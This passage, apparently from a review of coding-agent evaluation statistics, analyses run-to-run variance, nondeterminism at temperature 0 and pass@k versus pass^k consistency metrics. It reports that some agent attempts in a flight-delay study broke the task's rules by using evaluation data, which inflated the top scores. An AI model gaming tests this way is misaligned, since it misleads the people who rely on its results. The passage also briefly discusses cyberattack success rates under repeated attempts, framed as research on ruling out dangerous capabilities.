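An evaluator can follow the advice to add tasks only if more tasks exist. OpenAI could not simply produce another 480 problems like the 20 in OpenAI-Proof Q&A. If an agent with DeepSWE-preview's values of B and W attempted 20 tasks once each, its standard error would be 10.6 points. Unlimited attempts at each task would reduce that only to 7.5 points, so neither would give a precise estimate of the agent's performance on such problems in general. Repeats would still help distinguish problems the agent never solves from those it solves occasionally.

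The calculated margin of error is also less reliable for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas tend to greatly understate uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks. These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve.

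A large benchmark may contain less information than its size suggests. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, was three times as large once he accounted for many questions being about the same passage. The original SWE-bench covers just 12 projects, and an agent that works well with Django's code will probably do well on many of the Django tasks. Another 500 tasks from the same projects might therefore add less precision than the formula implies. Neither those tasks nor more attempts at the existing ones would show much about how the agent performs on other kinds of software.

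### A fixed set of tasks or a population

The argument for new tasks applies only when estimating performance on the wider population of tasks, which Milletarì and Kundu treat as a separate target from performance on the benchmark itself. If the evaluator only wants to know how an agent does on these 500 tasks, the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error and B/N drops out of the formula. This leaves only W/(N·K), which repeats can make as small as the evaluator likes. For DeepSWE-preview, the standard error falls from 1.5 points with one run to 0.5 with ten. Adding new tasks would change what the evaluator is measuring.

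Leaderboards rank agents on fixed sets of tasks, and according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, only a few percentage points often separate the top places. Suppose one agent is truly 2 points better than another on the same 500 tasks, and both agents' scores vary from run to run as much as DeepSWE-preview's. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the weaker agent would score higher about one time in six. If each agent's score is averaged over ten runs, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and the weaker agent would score higher only about one time in 700.

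Close comparisons are also difficult for the wider population of tasks. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' per-question scores on popular tests. Comparing this way removes some of the error from the choice of questions but none from the randomness in the models' answers, so variation between attempts makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

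Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 questions. The calculation contains an arithmetic slip, and its stated assumptions give about 730. More importantly, it assumes that a model's score on a question does not vary between attempts. If success probabilities are again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each model makes one attempt per question, the same formula gives about 3,600 questions, well over the number in the original SWE-bench.

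A single run also can't show how much the score would vary if the evaluator repeated it. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs. If all five attempts at each task would have the same outcome, one run gives the exact five-run score, but an evaluator who stops after one run can't know that. It proposes attempting every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, which takes 1,100 attempts instead of 4,400.

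## The case against relying on a single run

The main evidence that single runs mislead comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, who repeated their runs on a scale that few researchers can afford.

### Ten runs of the same agents

The researchers tested three models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model worked in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. Nano-agent is a minimal harness that the researchers wrote. R2E-Gym has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained in it.

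The team also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the one it scores highest. At 0, it should always pick the highest-scoring token. Three models, two harnesses and two temperatures make 12 configurations. Each configuration ran ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives each configuration's average score and the standard deviation between its runs, in percentage points.

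| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

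The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The gap was widest for the highest-scoring configuration, Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, whose runs scored between 60.6% and 66.6%.

These gaps overstate how far two runs usually differ, because they compare the best of ten runs with the worst. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the study, two runs of the same agent differ by 1.7 points on average and by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Differences of this size are still enough to undermine many published comparisons. If a researcher made a useless change to such an agent and ran the old and new versions once each, the new version would score at least 2 points higher about one time in six.

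Bjarnason and colleagues describe their 24.9-point figure in two ways. Their introduction and conclusion present it as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, while their results section gives it as the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Only the second description fits their other numbers, because DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a larger gap of 37.4 points between its best case (pass@5, 52.9%) and its worst case (pass^5, 15.5%). The 24.9 points therefore measure how much four extra attempts can help, not how far single-run scores vary.

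### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Evaluators often set the temperature to 0, hoping to get the same result every time. In the table, the standard deviation rose at temperature 0 in four of the six comparisons and fell in none. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation (if the observed value is 1.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7), so the rises may be chance, but temperature 0 clearly did not remove the variation. It also changed what the team was measuring, since DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower in one harness and 15 points lower in the other.

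The variation at temperature 0 starts with rounding. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model calculates each candidate token's score from a very large number of such sums.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Companies that run models process many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the routines on the chip split up their sums differently depending on the size of the input. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on which other requests arrive at the same time. This usually has no effect because the top token leads by a wide margin, but when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can swap them, as *How Much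 Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes.

Rounding explains only part of the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by He and collaborators at the company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that the arithmetic can be repeatable for a given batch, but results still vary because users don't control which batch their request joins. Mixture-of-experts models can add another source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their components, and according to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of components can depend on the other requests in the batch.

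Engineers can fix much of this variation with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to adopt them. These routines guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software, and an evaluator who accesses a model over the internet depends on the provider to use them. The agent's tools can also introduce differences, for example when a command takes longer than usual and hits a time limit.

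Making an agent deterministic would solve only part of the problem. It would settle every near-tie the same way each time, but it might settle some of them differently on a different chip or with a trivially reworded prompt. Its score would still depend partly on luck, and repeating the same run would no longer show how much.

### How one token can change the outcome

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it. Once two attempts differ by one token, the model is working from different texts, and the attempts tend to move further apart. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same harness, the medians were tokens 9 and 32, respectively.

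In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B attempted a Django task twice in nano-agent at temperature 0. The task was to add a method for looping directly over the pages produced by Paginator, a class that splits a long list into pages. The two attempts were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, the first continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the second with a plan to check the Django source code.

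The first attempt then searched only `django/core/paginator.py`, a file whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched the whole `django/core/` directory. Both found the right code. The first attempt failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second examined the surrounding code more carefully, put the method in the right place, and passed.

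Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the difference at token 94. That is plausible, but a single pair of attempts can't establish it, because the first attempt had already reached the right file before the mistake that made it fail. Most pairs of attempts that diverge early still both pass or both fail. The chance that two attempts at a task get different results is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The standard deviation of 1.2 points for this configuration implies that two attempts at the same task would get different results only about 14% of the time. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, the figure is about 22%.

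### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues used a standard formula to calculate how many runs each of two agents needs before an evaluator can reliably detect a difference between them:

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ is the true difference between the agents' scores. Setting z_α/2 = 1.96 means two equally good agents will appear to differ significantly only 5% of the time. Setting z_β = 0.84 means the test will detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time.

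The standard error of the difference between two averages of n runs is σ√(2/n). The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting the true difference, δ, equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, n is 2 × 2.80² × 1.5²/2², or 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs per agent. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples n to 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs. Both results match the published figures. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the study.

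| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on SWE-bench Verified would take 9,000 attempts, and a 1-point difference would take 36,000. With one run per agent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 5.9 points. A true 2-point improvement would be statistically significant only about one time in six.

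The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it leaves out the error from the choice of tasks. It also assumes that run scores roughly follow a bell curve, which is a mild assumption for an average over 500 tasks. Of the study's 12 configurations, 11 passed a test of this assumption, although with ten runs the test would detect only large departures.

A more serious problem is that the evaluator must already know σ. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal and advises teams to measure the variation in their own setup first. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each of its eight baseline settings three times and used the resulting standard deviations to judge 15 experiments that it ran only once each. But three runs give such a rough estimate that the true standard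 deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the observed value.

An evaluator with no good estimate of the standard deviation between runs can assume the largest possible value. The variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, and it is never more than 0.25. The standard deviation of a score from independent attempts at 500 tasks therefore cannot exceed √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. Even at that maximum, 20 runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference.

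### Fifty-two runs on one task

A team that wants an agent for one particular job can't average out luck over 500 tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much an agent's work varies in that situation. They gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to make it more accurate. They scored each program by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148 on a million flights that the agents never saw.

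The main experiment paired each of three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Each of the six pairings made 52 attempts under the same settings. Excluding attempts that broke the task's rules, the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between attempts by the same pairing. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation between attempts came from the agents' choices.

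Small comparisons were unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same model by averaging three attempts from each, the weaker harness came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of those attempts. Using a power formula, they estimated that it would take 39 to 113 attempts per harness to distinguish the best from the worst on a given model. Switching to a larger model, GLM-5.3, had a clearer benefit, raising the average score by 0.0091 (7.1 standard errors), but the smaller model would still win 28% of comparisons based on one attempt each.

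The score from a single attempt could also be misleadingly high. Ten of the 312 attempts broke the rules, either by training on data reserved for evaluation or by using information from the whole batch of flights to predict each one. They included the seven highest-scoring attempts. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

These effect sizes were measured on one task with one year of data. On flights from the following year, the programs that followed the rules kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program, although results still varied more between attempts by the same pairing than between pairings. The run counts also don't apply to benchmarks, because averaging over 500 tasks with similar independent variation would make the standard deviation about 22 times smaller.

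### Whether stronger models vary less

Both studies used open-weight models, and in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments only Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved more than about a third of the tasks. Defenders of single runs could reasonably reply that the best current agents vary less from run to run.

Single-run scores should vary less when agents have nearly mastered a benchmark. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the top agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51. If those results never change between runs, only the other 164 tasks can make scores vary. Even if an agent had a 50% chance of solving each one, the standard deviation would be 1.3 points, below the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. But when agents solve mostly the same tasks, the differences between their scores also shrink, and detecting a 1-point difference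 at that level of variation would still take 26 runs per agent.

Weak agents can be just as steady, because they fail every time. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests improvements to qualities of code other than its function, GPT-4.1 in a small harness scored 0.0 in all five runs. How steady an agent's scores are depends on how strong it is relative to the benchmark.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the objection. The researchers ran seven frontier models five times each on 100 new tasks written by professional engineers. The tasks give partial credit, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67.3%. The researchers conclude that rerunning the agents "barely moves the scores". The 95% margins for run-to-run variation were only ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, compared with ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks.

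That conclusion applies to averages of five runs. The margin for a single run is √5 times as wide, or about ±0.9 to ±4.2 points, and for Opus 5.5 it is nearly as large as the margin for the choice of tasks. The smallest five-run margin, ±0.4 for Claude Fable 5.1, was probably due to luck. Fable's attempts at the same task varied more than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. With that much variation, the margin should have been at least ±1.5 if the attempts were independent.

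Partial credit also reduces the variation, because an attempt that narrowly fails still earns most of the points. Counting only full-credit attempts as successes converts the results to the pass-or-fail scoring of SWE-bench. A task then adds to the variation only if the model earned full credit in some of its five attempts but not all. Each such task adds between 0.2 and 0.3 to the estimated sum of p(1 − p), which gives the standard deviations in the last column.

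| Model | Score with partial credit | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with mixed results | Estimated pass-or-fail standard deviation, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 38 | 2.8 to 3.4 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 21 | 2.0 to 2.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 24 | 2.2 to 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 8 | 1.3 to 1.6 points |
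| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 1.3 to 1.6 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0.9 to 1.1 points |

The stronger models vary more on these hard tasks. With 500 tasks of the same kind instead of 100, the standard deviation would be 1.2 to 1.5 points for Opus 5.5 and 0.9 to 1.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Both ranges are within the 0.7 to 1.8 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found for much weaker models. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and reran attempts that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5.

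Astra and Opus 5.5 have similar scores, but Astra is clearly steadier, so general ability doesn't determine the variation either. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeb*, found more support for the objection. They ran seven commercial models three times each on the task of building 32 web applications, with ten successive requests per application. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two best models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.7 points, while the weakest, GPT-5.6 Luna, had 4.3. But Opus 4.8, which scored almost as high as Sol, varied by 2.3 points, more than the much weaker Haiku 4.5 at 1.4, and three runs are too few to put these models in a firm order.

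The harness may matter as much as the model. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran nine combinations of model and harness three times on 65 tasks about making software faster. The model GLM had both the lowest standard deviation, 1.0 points in the Claude Code harness, and the highest, 5.9 in OpenCode. Depending on the combination, 23% to 51% of tasks scored zero in one run and above zero in another, and single runs could reverse the rankings.

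New benchmarks also tend to bring the problem back for the newest models, because benchmark makers choose tasks that those models often fail. On *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether agents can do the work of senior engineers, the three leading models passed between 46.1% and 52.2% of their attempts. Even with three attempts per model at each of 60 tasks, the margin of error was at least ±7.3 points, too wide to rank the three. With one attempt per task, it would have been about ±12.7 points.

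### Whether longer tasks vary more

Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, because an early difference can affect more later steps. They did not test this, and the evidence from other studies is mixed.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a consistent part, which recurs in every attempt, and a random part, which changes between attempts. They collected at least 30 attempts per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The random share of the error grew with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, including on SWE-bench. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the team also compared the longer half of the attempts at each task with the shorter half. The longer attempts again had the larger random share, although the two halves had similar average scores.

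This is good evidence that long attempts fail less predictably. It doesn't show that benchmark scores vary more, because a model whose errors are entirely random can still have a very stable score if it rarely fails. Random errors may also be what makes some attempts long, if an agent that goes wrong by chance then takes extra steps to recover.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. For the four strongest models, the variance of success was 2.4 to 2.6 times as high on the long tasks as on the short ones. For the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, it was about a quarter as high. They explain that strong models sometimes fail long tasks, while weak ones nearly always do.

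Khanal and colleagues measure variance between tasks, however, not between runs, and the success rates alone account for most of the pattern. The best model on this measure, MiniMax M2.5, passed 93.9% of attempts on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones. P(1 − P), where P is the success rate, rises by a factor of 2.4 between those two rates, close to the 2.6 they report. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose success rate fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, P(1 − P) falls to 0.3 times its value on the shorter tasks. So length may affect variation mainly by making tasks harder, which moves a strong model's success rate towards 50% and a weak model's towards zero.

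Difficulty had little effect on consistency in *ORAgentBench* (2026), where an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried each of 107 planning and optimisation problems three times. The agent's results were mixed on 11 of the 32 easy tasks, 12 of the 41 medium ones and 10 of the 34 hard ones, or roughly 30% of each group. Long tasks can also give an agent time to correct itself. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that departing from the usual sequence of tools did more damage in shorter tasks, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

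The ExpertCrowd-SWE results suggest that how much an agent's scores vary between attempts may depend more on the number of steps it takes than on the length of the task. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 33 steps per attempt and Grok 4.6 needed 73, while the other five models took between 127 and 166. Astra and Grok had the smallest differences in partial-credit scores between attempts at the same task. With only seven models, this could easily be a coincidence. A proper test would vary the number of steps while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

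## The case for scoring consistency

An evaluator can measure an agent's pass@1 very precisely with enough repeated runs. Advocates of consistency scoring argue that pass@1 is still the wrong target, because an average over tasks doesn't show whether an agent that solved a task once will solve it again.

### Two agents with the same average

The earlier example of two agents with a pass@1 of 50% illustrates the objection. The steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks, and the erratic agent has a 50% chance on every task. With three attempts per task, the steady agent's pass@3 and pass^3 both stay at 50%, while the erratic agent's pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

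The steady agent is easier to work with. A team might learn that it always fixes bugs in date handling and never fixes bugs in memory management, and assign work accordingly. The erratic agent's past successes don't predict which of its next fixes will work, so the team has to check them all.

### From customer service to four kinds of reliability

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k to test customer service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model and handles returns or flight changes under a written company policy. The grader checks that the agent gave the customer the required information and that the final database matches the one outcome the policy allows. Yao and colleagues reasoned that pass@k suits code generation, where tests can pick out a working solution, but that a company handling the same request many times needs every attempt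 to succeed.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been only 2% if it had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always solved the same tasks, so its consistency was between these two extremes. Part of the drop from 61% may be due to the simulated customer, which worded the same request differently each time.

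*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure consistency separately. This ratio is 1 for the steady agent and 0.25 for the erratic one.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that consistency is only one of four properties that evaluators should measure separately. They take the four from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

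- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and failing tools.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for agents that keep a memory or act on outside systems.

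Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and average this over the tasks. A task scores 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if exactly half succeed. An agent that fails every attempt at every task therefore scores 1.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^3 / pass@1 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
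| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Never solves any task | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined | 1 |

These values assume that the success rates are known. If they are estimated from five attempts per task, as in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the erratic agent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five attempts can't split evenly and are often lopsided by chance.

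The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 customer service tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 general assistant tasks. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over that period, and barely at all on the assistant tasks. Most models coped well with deliberate tool failures, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction. The models' confidence matched their success rates noticeably better over time, but their consistency improved little.

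Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula may also explain part of the pattern, because a small model that fails the same tasks every time gets a high consistency score. Neither benchmark consists of coding tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

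Rabanser and colleagues give two reasons not to assume that agents will become reliable simply by improving. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and benchmark makers keep producing harder tasks. They do accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent.

### Three attempts at each task in SWE Atlas

For coding agents there is more direct evidence from Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. It has three types of task:

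- In 124 question-answering tasks, the agent explores and runs a program, then explains something about it in writing. Some of these ask for the root cause of a fault.
- In 90 test-writing tasks, the agent writes tests for a described behaviour. The tests must pass on the working code and fail after the evaluator replaces the relevant code with an empty stub. A language model also checks that they cover the required cases.
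- In 70 refactoring tasks, the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. The project's tests must still pass, and a language model checks, for example, that the agent removed the old code.

Software engineers wrote the tasks and rubrics, and three experts reviewed each task. An LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.5) marks each written answer yes or no on about ten rubric items, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them.

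One question is about why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. This happens because two contacts can share a reply address, and the program uses the first match it finds. GPT-5.4 found this cause, set up a database with two such contacts, sent four test replies, and showed that one went to the wrong user. Its answer failed because the rubric also required a test in which no contact matched, even though it would have correctly explained the fault to a developer.

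Strict grading of this kind can make an agent look inconsistent. An agent that meets each of ten rubric items 95% of the time, independently, passes 60% of its attempts, but its pass^3 is only about 21%, even though its answers are all nearly complete. The judge probably adds little variation. When it graded 30 answers five times each, it gave the same mark every time on 99.2% of the 510 rubric items.

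Raghavendra and colleagues gave each agent three attempts per task. The table shows their results for agents in the model makers' own harnesses. The last column gives the pass^3 each agent would have if it were equally likely to solve every task.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 / pass@1 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 0.67 | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.9% | 29.2% | 0.70 | 7.4% |
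| GPT-5.3 Codex | 37.4% | 24.3% | 0.65 | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 22.9% | 0.66 | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.6% | 14.4% | 0.46 | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 13.9% | 0.55 | 1.6% |

Raghavendra and colleagues report that scores fall two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3. But the fall must have been at least 3.3-fold for the weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, because its pass@1 of 15.2% and pass^3 of 6.0% imply that it solved at least 19.8% of the tasks at least once in three attempts.

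Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 come close to the example of two agents with the same average. Their pass@1 scores are only 3.3 percentage points apart, but Opus solved 22.9% of the tasks in all three attempts and Sonnet only 14.4%. That 8.5-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors, even when the two models are treated as if they had been tested on separate sets of tasks, so it is probably real. A team that compared them only on pass@1 would miss most of the difference.

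The published margins of error for pass@1 are about ±3.3 points for the leading models, but they are calculated as if the 852 attempts came from 852 different tasks. For GPT-5.4, a margin that allows for the choice of tasks would be between ±4.5 and ±5.2 points. *SWE Atlas* also reports pass^3 only for the three task types combined, so it doesn't show whether agents are less consistent at explaining code than at changing it.

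### Choosing a figure by purpose

Pass@1 is the right figure for estimating how much work an agent will complete. If a company has 1,000 different bugs and allows one attempt at each, the steady agent and the erratic agent will each fix about 500.

Pass^k suits recurring, unattended work. If an agent handles the same kind of build failure every night without review, one success is of little use unless the agent can repeat it. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect the same quality every time. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but is unacceptable if it works alone.

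*Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) also recommends pass^k for jobs with several steps that must all succeed. Pass^k fits these jobs less well because the steps are usually different tasks. Suppose a job consists of three tasks picked at random. The steady agent completes it only if all three come from the half it can solve, which happens 12.5% of the time. The erratic agent also completes it 12.5% of the time, although its pass^3 is a quarter of the steady agent's. For a chain of unrelated tasks, pass@1 raised to the power of the number of steps is a better guide.

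Pass@k is useful when retrying is easy and something can reliably identify a success. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects to using it in other cases because a large enough k makes almost anything look good. A 20-sided die has a 5% chance of landing on a chosen number, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. He accepts the measure for simple tasks with a reliable grader and no person in the loop.

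The flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka met those conditions, because every attempt produced a program that a computer could score. Rejecting programs that broke the rules and keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical final score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 increase in the average score from switching to a larger model.

Developers can also use pass@k to see what training changed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that with a large k, it shows whether an agent can ever solve a task. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on business tasks. Its pass@1 rose by about 9 points, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training had mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

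### Ruling out a dangerous capability

A low pass@1 can be falsely reassuring when the task is an attack. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a challenge involving badly used cryptography that a model solved in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. An attacker who paid for 100 attempts would spend $381 and have an 82% chance of at least one success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that attacks that often fail on a single attempt can approach 100% success when repeated.

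The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an Anthropic model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Its pass^3 would be under 1%, but three successes are enough to show that the model can complete the attack.

Showing that a model lacks a capability takes many more attempts. A model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. A model with a 1% chance would fail 299 times in a row about as often.

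These calculations apply to attackers who can retry freely. Irregular points out that a failed attempt on a well-defended target may alert the defenders or close the way in. Against such a target, the chance of success within a few attempts matters more than the average cost.

### Why retries help less with explanations

A reader often can't recognise a wrong explanation without redoing part of the diagnosis. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of identifying the faulty data-loading routine in the invented training bug on each independent attempt, giving a pass@5 of 83%. A researcher could test each explanation by reversing the suspected change and repeating part of the training run. If each test takes a day, she will need 3.3 days on average to find a correct explanation.

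Some explanations are much easier to check than others. A developer could confirm the cause of the Django username bug with one line of Python that tests the old pattern on a name ending in a line break. Pass@k is therefore informative for bugs like that one but much less so for a fault that takes a day of computing to reproduce.

The researcher could skip the tests and accept the explanation the agent gives most often, but this works only if that explanation is right.

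### Agents that are consistently wrong

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, measured how often coding agents fail the same way every time. Four models each attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five projects, five times per task in the same simple harness. Mehta recorded how often each model submitted a fix and how often the fix passed the tests. He also counted silent semantic failures, his term for tasks on which a model submitted a fix on all five attempts and every fix was wrong.

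| Model | Attempts with a fix submitted | Attempts that passed | Tasks with five wrong fixes | Share of failed attempts from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

On most tasks, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five. Claude passed all five on 27 tasks, so its pass^5 was 54%, not far below its pass@1 of 65%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^5 would have been about 12%. Claude therefore resembled the steady agent on these tasks, and pass^5 added fairly little to what its average already showed.

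In one example, a function in the astronomy library Astropy silently converted a certain kind of data, and the correct fix removed the conversion. Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning about a future change in all five attempts, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

Mehta concludes that the models misread a task the same way each time instead of making random errors. The Astropy example fits this, but his general evidence is weaker. Five failures don't prove that a model can never solve a task, since a model with a 20% chance of solving it on each attempt would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. He also shows that a model's wrong fixes for one task are far more similar to one another than to fixes for other tasks. But any two fixes for the same bug are likely to change the same part of the code, so some resemblance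 is expected even if the errors differ. For GPT-5, the average textual overlap between wrong fixes for the same task was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

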